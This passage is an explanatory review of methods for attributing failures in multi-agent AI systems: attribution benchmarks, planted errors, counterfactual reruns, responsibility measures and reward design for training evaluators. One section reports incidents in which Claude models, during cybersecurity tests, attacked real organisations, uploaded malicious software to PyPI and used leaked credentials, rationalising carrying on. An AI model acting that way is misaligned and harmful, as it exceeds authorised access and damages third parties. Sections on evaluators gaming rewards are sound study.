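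The wrong answer appeared at step 19, but that step only repeated a count that was already wrong. If an evaluator blamed step 19, an engineer would end up fixing the wrong part of the system.

### The earliest step that would have changed the outcome

Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025, gives the task a precise definition. The decisive error is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned failure into success, and the agent that took this step is responsible. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, express the definition in roughly this form:

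t* = min { t : Z(run) = 0 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 1 }

Here *Z* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Everything before step *t* stays the same, and the agents carry on from the corrected step. In the film example, step 12 contained no mistake, and correcting either step 16 or step 19 would have produced the right answer, so the definition gives step 16.

The benchmark has 184 logs of failed runs, which experts labelled by hand. In 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps, an algorithm assembled the team of agents. The other 58 used hand-built teams and average 52 steps. In the original tests, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

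Newer methods do better by organising the log before a model judges it. Deng and colleagues' method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then looks for events that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each came from and whether later steps repeated or corrected it. Finally, a model chooses the decisive error. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final result, following the points where one agent handed work to another and the distinctive numbers or phrases that recur across steps.

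The table shows how often each method was right. The two Who&When results come from different underlying models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the method.

| Logs | Method and model | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (184 logs) | Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When (184 logs) | Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
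| LongRCA (1,140 logs, 156 steps on average) | Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Long logs remain difficult. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 each whole log, it found the step that caused the failure in 39.7% of the runs by algorithm-built teams but in only 2 of the 58 runs by hand-built ones. On LongRCA, even their own method came within five steps of the labelled error only 36% of the time. An engineer can use an evaluator with this record to decide where to look first, but its findings alone don't justify replacing or retraining an agent.

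The definition also leaves out causes other than the agents' own actions, which are the only answers Jin and colleagues accept. If a coding agent failed because a test server was down, an evaluator built this way would still have to blame one of the agent's steps.

An evaluator should therefore first check whether the agent was at fault. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines this question for software engineering tasks, some of which are defective. Human annotators almost always agreed on the answer, with a kappa of 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best AI judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with the ability to run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's own failures to the task, so letting an evaluator blame the environment can also lead it to excuse bad work.

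### When experts disagree about the step

People find it much harder to agree on a single step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 logs. The researchers hired three experts, after screening them with interviews and trial cases. Each expert marked every step that had helped to cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The experts disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases.

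Some of these differences come from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another considers it acceptable to start by writing code. Even if both read the log correctly, the first may see the decision to write code as the mistake, and the second may blame something that happened later.

MP-Bench keeps all the experts' answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. When the researchers asked models the same question several times, the models' answers covered different experts' views, and their reasons were close to the experts' own. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer, which made models look worse than they are.

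That is probably part of the explanation, but accepting more answers also makes it easier to be right by luck. In a ten-step log with one accepted answer, a random guess is right 10% of the time. With three accepted answers and three different random guesses, at least one guess is right 71% of the time. A fair test that allows several guesses would have to compare the model with a random guesser allowed the same number.

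The experts on MP-Bench also worked from logs, and a rerun could settle some of their disagreements. If two experts disagree about whether a better search at step 8 would have prevented the failure, an engineer can correct the search and rerun the task. A rerun can't show whether the agents should have searched the web first. An evaluator that blames the decision to write code should state the rule it thinks the agent broke, so that the operator can say whether the agent was supposed to follow it.

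### Errors planted on purpose

*Who&When Pro*, a much larger benchmark from 2026, needs no experts because it creates failures whose cause is known. It replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, plants an error there and lets the run continue. This method produced 12,326 failed runs, including some that involve images or video.

Evaluators score much higher on these runs. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs. It named the right agent in 85.4% of the 89 runs where they measured this. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because scores on them are close to the maximum.

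However, planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scored each step from that step's text alone. It found the planted error in all 311 cases from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents. Because the classifier never compared one step with another, it couldn't have checked what caused the failure, so a high score on these runs doesn't show that an evaluator has checked the cause.

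ALFAgent's logs had another flaw. The agent normally wrote down its reasoning at each step, but the reasoning fields were empty after a planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% on these runs and did not rely much on this clue. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Small models trained on the benchmark's own labels, which had scored almost 100%, lost between 31 and 99 points.

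The same study shows why a company choosing an evaluator should ask for results on natural failures. On AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 planted errors and 55 natural failures, GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads only the words of the current step both scored 50.3% overall. But their results on the two kinds of failure were very different:

| | Planted errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
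| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The choice of score also matters, because one that gives partial credit can make an evaluator that wrongly blames agents look better than it is. *Aegis* (2025) and *AgenTracer* plant errors mainly to produce training data, but *Aegis* also includes a test in which an evaluator must name every agent at fault. Xu and Gao found that blaming all the agents every time scored 49.2% with partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents at fault counted, blaming all of them scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

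### Rerunning the agent with one thing changed

Who&When defines a cause by what would have happened if a step had been different, but the evaluators tested on it only read the log and guess. A log alone may fit several explanations equally well, just as the complaints worker's records did. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who says an agent failed because of something in its history should test the claim by running the agent again, or use a method that others have validated against such tests. Their proposal amounts to five steps:

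1. Save the state of the run at the point in question. This includes the agent's surroundings, such as files and databases, the internal state of the running programs, and the history that the agent sees.
2. Restore the saved state, continue without changing anything, and measure how closely the result matches the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this measurement a replay certificate.
3. Restore the state again and change only the factor that the explanation names.
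4. Let the same agent continue from both versions, repeatedly if chance affects the result.
5. Compare the outcomes, and report them together with the replay certificate.

Suppose an evaluator says that a coding agent failed because it misread an error message at step 30. To test this, an engineer restores the run just after that step and replaces the misreading in the agent's history with a correct reading. If the agent then succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 4 of 20 when the misreading is left in place, the evaluator was probably right. If it succeeds in only 5 of 20, the misreading made little difference, even if it looks like a serious mistake in the log.

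The unchanged attempts are essential because agents sometimes succeed on a second try anyway. Suppose an agent would succeed in 40% of reruns without any correction, and an engineer separately "corrects" each of ten harmless steps, rerunning the agent once each time. The chance that at least one correction appears to fix the failure is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. An engineer who then applied the rule about the earliest decisive step would probably blame a harmless step.

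Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to change an agent's history:

- Repair the errors in it, as in the example of the misread message.
- Keep the words the same but change who appears to have written them. In an experiment they describe, changing only the apparent source of a wrong claim raised the rate at which models corrected it by 23 to 93 percentage points.
- Replace the history with harmless text of the same length, to find out whether the agent failed simply because it had too much to read.
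- Insert an error that was not there before, to see whether it produces the same failure.

Changing the history isn't enough if the suspected error also changed the agent's environment. Suppose the agent deleted a file at step 10. If an engineer removes the deletion from the history but leaves the file missing, the result is a situation that could never have occurred. The engineer has to restart from before step 10 or restore the file as well.

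In a test called ChainSWE, agents had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers had already fixed all the earlier ones, but only 36.5% when they had to build on the code left by earlier attempts. The inherited software accounted for 48% of the later failures. An evaluator that read only the log of a later attempt could easily blame that attempt for damage done before it began.

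Several research teams already rerun agents with something changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the methods they discuss includes a replay certificate, so readers can't tell how closely the reruns matched the original runs.

### Identical copies that behaved differently

The unchanged rerun would be unnecessary if a saved state identical to the original always behaved the same way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether it does, using 24 saved states from AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for agents. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. Its tools failed at random, 5% of the time in one condition and 20% in the other.

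The researchers started each restored copy with the same random seed as the live run, which is the number that determines a program's whole sequence of random draws. The five restored copies of each state always behaved identically to one another. But they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The copies used the right sequence of random numbers but started at the beginning, while the live run was already partway through. A tool call that failed in the live run could therefore succeed in the copy. When the researchers also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 states matched the live run in both conditions.

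An engineer who only compared the copies with each other, or only checked whether the task succeeded, would have missed the problem. The copies agreed perfectly, and the final grade never changed because the script retried each failed tool up to ten times and always recovered.

The experiment therefore shows that a rerun can be unfaithful, but not that this leads to wrong attributions. A real agent might respond to a failed tool by giving up or changing its plan, and the difference could then affect the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this.

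Exact replay may also be impossible when another company runs the model. The researchers sent identical requests with the same seed to one such model, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. An engineer using an outside model can still compare success rates over many attempts, after first checking that unchanged reruns behave like the original agent on average.

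### What rerunning costs, and when it is impossible

Reading a log costs much less than rerunning the agent. Luo and colleagues' method used about 22,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for) per log to judge LongRCA logs, which average 156 steps. A rerun repeats all the agent's work from the restored point onwards, and one rerun is rarely enough.

A standard formula gives the number of attempts needed for each version:

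n ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (2.8 / d)²

Here *p* is the typical success rate and *d* is the difference the engineer wants to detect. The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If *p* is about 0.5, detecting a difference of 50 percentage points takes about 16 attempts with the change and 16 without. Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 390 of each.

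Testing every step of a 156-step run for a large effect would therefore take about 5,000 partial reruns. It makes more sense to have an evaluator that reads logs pick out a few suspect steps and to rerun only those. Testing three steps would take about 100 reruns. An operator might do that before replacing an agent that handles thousands of jobs, but probably not for one minor failure.

Some reruns require very little computation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses τ-bench, a set of tests that grades an agent by the final contents of a database. Replaying the recorded changes to the database doesn't require calling a model. But some agents fail because they never made a required change. These failures leave no action to replay, so the researchers instead label the point where the agent gave up.

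In other cases, nobody can rerun the failure. The operator may not have saved the state, or the provider may have withdrawn the model. A customer who received the agent's e-mail has already read it and replied. Repeating an action that harmed someone would harm them again. Engineers can sometimes build a simulation instead, but then they have to show that the agent behaves in it as it did in reality.

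An operator who expects to hold agents responsible should therefore save the agents' states during the run, including the position of any random number generator. If a rerun is impossible, the evaluator should report that its explanation is untested. If the log supports more than one explanation, the evaluator should abstain.

### Failures with several causes

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause when a run contains two independent mistakes. Suppose one agent looks up last year's prices and another forgets to add tax. Correcting only one mistake still leaves the total wrong, so neither step meets Who&When's definition, even though both agents contributed to the failure.

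Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to handle such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Their degree of responsibility depends on how many other things would have to change before the factor in question made a difference:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before one choice can affect the result. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. For one voter's choice to matter, five other people would have to switch sides, making the result 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1.

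In the pricing example, each agent's mistake would have been decisive if the other agent had done its job, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. An engineer has to correct two steps at once to find such pairs by rerunning. A 50-step run contains 1,225 possible pairs, so testing them is practical only for a short list of suspected steps.

When one agent makes a mistake and a reviewing agent fails to catch it, correcting either step would have saved the job, so each agent has a responsibility of 1. The Who&When definition would identify only the first agent, because its step came first. An engineer who followed that definition might overlook the reviewer, even though fixing the reviewer could be easier and might prevent many other failures.

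These numbers are not shares of a total. In the 6–5 election, six people each have a responsibility of 1, so a company couldn't use the measure to divide a fine among them. The result also depends on which possible causes the analyst includes. If nobody lists the test server, it can't receive any responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, based on what each person knew. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an agent that relied on a wrong figure from a normally dependable database may be fully responsible for a failure but deserve little blame.

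### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

An investigation can find fault with both an agent and its surroundings, as a series of incidents in 2026 shows. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic, which develops Claude, later found a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to break into a target machine and find hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

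In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as evidence that they believed it. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a longer assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements. It also faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for recklessly pursuing the task despite the risk of harm.

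The revised view rests partly on reruns. Anthropic restarted the models at points in the original transcripts and edited the evidence in front of them:

- Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, although it became more likely to mention possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A false belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not fully explain what it did.
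- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often.
- An unreleased research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised the target was real. In most reruns it carried on, so its good behaviour in the original incident may have been luck.

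An evaluator that looked only at what happened would have given the research model too much credit. The reruns also suggest different remedies. Clearer instructions about permitted targets might have stopped Opus 4.7, but information about the setting had little effect on Mythos 5 until that information was unmistakable.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended, and it has set new requirements for the outside partners that run such tests. It also holds that a model should behave well when other protections fail. These positions are consistent because blaming the test setup does not excuse the model, or the reverse. If either isolation or a more careful model would alone have prevented the harm, the setup and the model each have a responsibility of 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure.

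Comparing models under the same conditions gives further evidence of the model's role in a failure. In a simulated version of the misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same flawed test, so the flaw can't explain the difference. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for real systems.

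Anthropic was also judging its own products and tests. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and its staff for a separate investigation. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, so the assessment explains more about what the model did wrong than about why it did so.

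## Training an evaluator to attribute causes well

To learn to attribute causes, an evaluator needs examples whose cause someone knows without relying on an earlier judgement. Suppose the complaints department's rating software were instead rewarded for writing reviews similar to the company's old performance reviews, which would be the easiest way to train it. It would learn the managers' mistakes, as a hiring algorithm trained on recruiters' past decisions learns theirs. Testing it against other old reviews would not reveal those mistakes.

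### Getting cases with known causes

Simulation is the cheapest source of training examples with known causes. An engineer could write a program that creates 1,000 imaginary workers, gives each one a level of care, assigns them easy and hard cases the way the supervisor does, and draws a result for each case. The evaluator sees only the records a real company would have, while the engineer knows how careful each worker was. But the evaluator also learns the engineer's assumptions, such as how much a hard case lowers the chance of success, so the engineer should vary them between batches.

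Engineers can also make training examples from real runs when the evaluator is judging AI agents. *AgenTracer* collected runs by six multi-agent systems on coding, mathematics and general tasks, and labelled them in two ways.

For failed runs, the researchers gave a language model the log, the error messages and the correct answer. Working forward from the first step, the model proposed a small correction that was not supposed to give away the solution, and the agents continued from there. The researchers labelled the first step whose correction led to success as the one at fault. For successful runs, they corrupted a randomly chosen step, let the agents continue, and kept the run if it now failed. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures.

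Some of these labels are probably wrong. The published procedure tries each correction once and never compares it with an unchanged rerun, so a harmless step can be blamed if the second attempt succeeds by luck. The correcting model also has access to the answer, and a hint that leaks part of it could make a run succeed even if the corrected step contained no mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for chance by having the same agent redo a step and measuring how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. An engineer could use the size of that shift as the label instead of a yes or no.

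The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to find the faulty agent and step. The table shows its results on Who&When, whose logs were not in the training data. None of the models was given the correct answer to the task.

| Who&When logs | Qwen3-8B before training | Qwen3-8B after training | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built teams, right agent | 39.5% | 63.8% | 50.0% |
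| Hand-built teams, exact step | 3.5% | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Algorithm-built teams, right agent | 60.3% | 63.7% | 51.1% |
| Algorithm-built teams, exact step | 5.6% | 37.3% | 38.8% |

Before training, the model almost never found the step, but afterwards it did so about as well as a much larger model of the time. There were only 58 logs from hand-built teams, so the difference between 20.7% and 19.0% is a single log.

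In one example, a team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula and gave the wrong region. Before training, Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6. After training, it attributed the failure to step 2, where another agent had fetched a file with the wrong date. When the researchers passed the trained model's diagnoses back to three multi-agent systems over several attempts, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%.

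*Aegis* relies entirely on planted errors. It started with runs that succeeded with the agents' randomness switched off, so that any later failure would result from the changes made to the run. A language model then altered an agent's instructions or replaced its output to imitate one of 14 kinds of error, such as skipping a check or withholding information from another agent. Other researchers had catalogued these kinds of error from more than 150 real failures. *Aegis* kept 9,533 runs that failed as a result of the changes. An evaluator trained on these runs has to name every faulty agent and the kind of error each one made.

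Training improved the evaluator much more on the researchers' own test of planted errors than on Who&When. Both tests were scored by F1, which is high only if an evaluator finds most of the faulty agents and wrongly blames few others. After training on labelled examples, Qwen2.5-14B's F1 score for naming agents rose from 35.8 to 76.5 on new planted errors, but only from 49.9 to 51.1 on Who&When. Reinforcement learning raised it less on the planted errors, to 49.7, but more on Who&When, to 54.4. An engineer who looked only at the first test would have chosen the version that transferred less well.

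Special training may not be the best way to get an accurate evaluator. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have a general-purpose model turn the log into a graph of subtasks, agents and steps, then search the graph for the origin of the error. Without training, this method found the exact step in 29.3% of the logs from hand-built teams and 52.0% of those from algorithm-built ones. Both figures are higher than the trained model's, although the test settings may differ. A builder should therefore first test how well a current model does with a well-organised log. Training makes more sense when the evaluator has to be small and cheap to run, or when a general model keeps making a mistake that examples could correct.

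### Pairs that separate conduct from luck

*Aegis* pairs each successful run with several faulty versions of it, which lets a model learn by comparison. But in these pairs the outcome always changes with the conduct, so an evaluator could judge them correctly by learning to infer fault from failure, which is the habit a builder wants to prevent.

Breaking that link requires two kinds of paired examples. In the first kind, the conduct is the same but the luck differs. For example, two workers handle the same complaint in the same way, but one customer accepts the offer and the other refuses it. If the file shows everything the workers did, the outcome adds no evidence about their conduct, and the evaluator should reach the same verdict on both.

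If the file shows only part of what they did, the outcome is some evidence about the rest, and the verdict should move as far as that evidence justifies. With the failure rates from the earlier Bayes calculation, where 10% of workers are careless, the correct probabilities of carelessness are:

| | After a failure | After a success | Correct difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 31% | 9% | 22 points |
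| Hard case | 11% | 9% | 2 points |

The builder can train the evaluator to match the last column. An evaluator that moves by 22 points on a hard case is blaming people for bad luck, and one that doesn't move at all on an easy case is ignoring evidence.

The other kind of pair keeps the outcome the same and changes the conduct. For example, two workers fail to settle a hard complaint, but only one had read the customer's earlier letters. The evaluator should give them different verdicts. Without such pairs, an evaluator could do well on the luck pairs by giving everyone the same verdict.

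Engineers can make both kinds from agents' runs. They can vary luck by replaying an agent's recorded steps and making a tool work in one copy and fail in the other. They can vary conduct alone by planting an error that another agent later corrects, so that the run still succeeds. *AgenTracer* and *Aegis* both discard such runs, because they keep a planted error only if it causes a failure. A builder should keep these runs as examples of poor work with a good result. The builder should also set some pairs aside, because an auditor will need pairs that the evaluator has never seen.

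### Choosing the reward

The simplest reward pays the evaluator for agreeing with the known cause. *AgenTracer* gives half the credit for the agent and half for the step, with partial credit for a near miss:

reward = ½ × exp(−(guessed step − true step)² / 2) + ½ × (1 if the agent is right, otherwise 0)

An evaluator that names the right agent but is off by one step scores 0.80, because its credit for the step falls to exp(−½), or about 0.61. If it is off by three steps, it gets almost no credit for the step. An answer that doesn't name both an agent and a step is in the wrong format and scores zero, as does any other misformatted answer. Guessing can therefore raise the evaluator's score but never lower it, and the evaluator has no way to report that the log is inconclusive. The *Aegis* reward subtracts points for false accusations, but it also gives no credit for abstaining on an unclear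 case.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by rerunning the agent with the proposed change and checking whether the outcome improves, so the scoring doesn't involve an AI judge. But a change can improve the outcome without addressing the original cause. For example, a later agent may be able to rescue a run by catching an error it didn't make. This reward is therefore better for training an evaluator to recommend repairs than to assign blame.

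If the evaluator states a probability, plain agreement is a poor reward because it pays the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected reward to an evaluator that reports what it actually believes. The Brier score is a common one:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that the worker was careless, and *y* is 1 if she was and 0 if she was not. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70%. An evaluator that states 70% scores 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79 on average, while one that states 100% scores 0.70. Exaggerating lowers the evaluator's average score even though "careless" is the more likely answer.

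Abstention needs more care, because too large a reward for it can teach an evaluator never to name a cause. Suppose an evaluator earns 1 point for naming the right cause, loses 1 for naming a wrong one, and earns 0.5 for abstaining. The evidence settles the cause in 60 of 100 cases, and the evaluator gets 70% of those right when it tries. In the other 40, naming any cause counts as wrong. Naming a cause in a settled case earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 for abstaining, so the evaluator scores highest by abstaining in all 100 cases.

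| Reward for abstaining | Judge the 60, abstain on the 40 | Abstain on all 100 | Judge all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every case | 44 | 50 | −16 |
| 0.5 only where the evidence settles nothing | 44 | 20 | −16 |

Rewarding abstention only when the records leave the cause unsettled removes the incentive to abstain needlessly. The engineer must know which situations those are, and can find them with a simulation. The engineer looks for two simulated departments that produce the same records for different reasons, one because a worker is careless and the other because her cases are hard. No evaluator could tell the two apart from the records, so it should abstain on both.

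Even the corrected reward can fail early in training, when the evaluator is bad at the task. Before training, Qwen3-8B found the exact step in 5.6% of the algorithm-built logs. With a point lost for each mistake, a model that weak would lose an average of 0.89 points per answer, and might learn to refuse to answer before it learned to judge well. A builder could avoid this by starting without the penalty and adding it once the evaluator gets most of the settled cases right.

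### Hiding the outcome

A company could hide the result of a case while the evaluator judges how the worker handled it. The evaluator would record a verdict, then see the result and revise the verdict only to the extent that the result is evidence of something the file left out. This works only if the file describes what the worker did, because a count of closed cases would give the evaluator nothing to judge once the results were hidden.

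Outcomes are also hard to hide completely. A customer's furious last message reveals the result, and an evaluator looking for the cause of an agent's failure has to know that the agent failed. But the evaluator can still assess each step without seeing the later ones.

In a related comparison, *AgenTracer* had models judge the same logs with and without the correct answer to the task. Qwen3-Coder named the right agent in 60.4% of the hand-built logs without the answer and 51.7% with it. GPT-4.1 did better with the answer on the algorithm-built logs, finding the exact step in 29.5% of them, compared with 21.9% without it. These results only hint that less information can sometimes help, because the comparison varied whether models knew how the task should have ended, not whether they knew how it actually ended, and the Qwen3-Coder difference amounts to just five logs.

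### Evidence before the verdict

A builder can also make the evaluator commit to its evidence before reaching a verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models that compared summaries of the same document. Most tests used two paraphrases with equal content, each with a label claiming that a language model or an older program had written it.

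Each judge used three methods. In the first, the baseline, it gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and then based its scores and verdict only on those notes, which it could not change.

| | Verdict first | Criteria first | Locked evidence first |
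|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised equal summaries as a tie, with no labels | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed the verdict when false labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Explanations that echoed a cue after one text was padded with extra words | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, judges given a list of criteria shifted their preference towards it more than judges given none. Locking the evidence first almost eliminated that shift. The study covers only summaries and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, so small differences between the models mean little.

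The method would be easy to adapt to causes. Before saying why the complaints worker closed few cases, the evaluator would have to list the records that support or count against each possible explanation. If it had found nothing on how difficult her cases were, the gap would be visible in its notes before it reached a conclusion that it might then defend.

### Training against named biases

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) train judges against 12 biases, including preferences for longer, more confident or better formatted answers, and reactions to gender and race. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, measures how many of a judge's correct verdicts become wrong after the researchers add a misleading feature.

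To make training data, they had GPT-4o write answers that contained subtle errors but had one of the features, such as a confident tone. They then rewarded judges for still preferring the better answer. The table compares how often the added features overturned a correct verdict for judges trained with and without these examples. Both groups had the same kind of general training.

| Judge | Ordinary training | With training against biases |
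|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, writing out its reasoning | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, giving only a score | 33.3% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, giving only a score | 31.2% | 9.3% |

The scoring judges' training also used a different objective, but most of the reduction came from the examples. Adding them without changing the objective lowered the Qwen scoring judge's rate from 33.3% to 14.4%.

The judges lost a little general ability. All three scored between 2.6 and 4 points lower on JudgeBench, a separate test of judging, though the scoring judges improved slightly on some other tests. Adding more biased pairs helped only up to a point. The reasoning judge did best with one biased pair for every four ordinary pairs, and with equal numbers of each, its agreement with people on another test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

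The 12 biases do not include outcome bias, so the training provides no direct evidence that a judge can learn to discount luck. The training also requires someone to name each bias in advance. Locking the evidence first requires neither training nor a list of biases, but it takes more computation for every verdict. The two methods could be combined, with the luck pairs used as examples of a thirteenth bias.

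### What causal reward models remove

Some judgements, such as whether an explanation is clear, have no known correct answer to reward. For these, developers often train a reward model on people's preferences and use it to score the evaluator's answers. If those people preferred long explanations, the reward model may give higher scores for length, and the evaluator will learn to pad its explanations. Causal reward models are designed to remove such influences.

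Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, target length, flattery, shortcuts based on particular concepts, and discrimination between demographic groups. Ideally, an answer would get the same score whatever the value of the irrelevant feature:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

*T(z)* is what the question and answer would have been if the feature, such as length, had the value *z*. Nobody can easily produce the same answer at half the length, so the researchers sort answers into groups by length and penalise the model when the distribution of its scores differs between groups. They report that this reduces all four biases.

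Applying the same penalty to luck would be a mistake, because it would push the evaluator to give successes and failures the same spread of scores even though careful workers succeed more often. In another version, Wang and colleagues apply the penalty separately to the answers people preferred and those they rejected. An engineer could adapt this version by comparing successes with failures only among workers whose conduct was equally good. Simulated workers would make that possible, since the engineer knows how careful each one was.

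Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, separate out irrelevant features without having to name them. They split the model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from only one. A second scorer predicts people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts that part until the predictions fail, so that it holds information irrelevant to preference.

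In one test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. An ordinary reward model trained on this data was 11.4 points less accurate on dialogue than one trained on clean data, because it had learned to reward the phrase. The researchers' own model lost 1.7 points. Its scores for mathematical answers also barely changed with the length of the answer.

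These "causal" methods reduce the influence of irrelevant features on a score, but they don't work out what caused an outcome, as someone judging people would need to. Yang and colleagues' model also learns what is relevant from people's preferences alone. If those people blamed unlucky workers, bad luck would predict their preferences, and the model could treat it as relevant to the score.

### How training fails

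An evaluator may learn to excuse everyone. If its builder tests it mainly on failures caused by bad luck, it will get excellent results simply because it never blames anyone. Tapwal and colleagues' test has a similar weakness, since a judge that called every comparison a tie would have looked perfectly resistant to false labels. This problem shows up in cases where the subject did cause the failure. The builder should report separately how often the evaluator blames subjects who weren't at fault, misses real faults, and abstains when the evidence is sufficient.

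The evaluator may also learn to recite caveats without acting on them. It writes that the worker's cases were hard and that caution is needed, then gives the score it would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest how this can happen. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B only on examples of GPT-4o reasoning about the biases, misleading features still overturned 26.4% of its correct verdicts, compared with 26.9% before. The examples had taught it little more than the form of careful reasoning. The rate fell to 10.8% after they also rewarded it for correct verdicts. To check for this problem, a builder can include the caseload in only one of two copies of a file and see whether the score changes as well as the text.

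Another risk of synthetic cases is that the evaluator learns to recognise them. In the *Aegis* experiments, scores on new planted errors kept rising throughout training, but scores on Who&When peaked after two passes through the data and then fell. The researchers concluded that the model had begun to fit the style of their synthetic runs. The marks left by synthesis can be so strong that Xu and Gao's classifier found planted errors from the text of single steps.

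JudgeBiasBench may contain a subtler case. After training against biases, all three judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the altered answers than on the originals. In most of these tests, the misleading feature was always on the worse answer, so the judges may have learned that a confident or well-formatted answer is probably wrong, which is a bias in the opposite direction. An evaluator of workers could similarly learn to dismiss every mention of a hard caseload as an excuse, or to accept every one as a valid explanation. To prevent this, builders should put each feature on the better and the worse case equally often, and test the evaluator on natural failures from a system that supplied none of the training data.

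Finally, the evaluator may give reasons that did not lead to its score. The judges in Tapwal and colleagues' study gave different explanations when the labels changed, even when the verdict stayed the same. Two different explanations can't both fully account for the same verdict. As with labels and earlier scores, a builder can test a stated reason only by changing the fact it cites and running the evaluator again.

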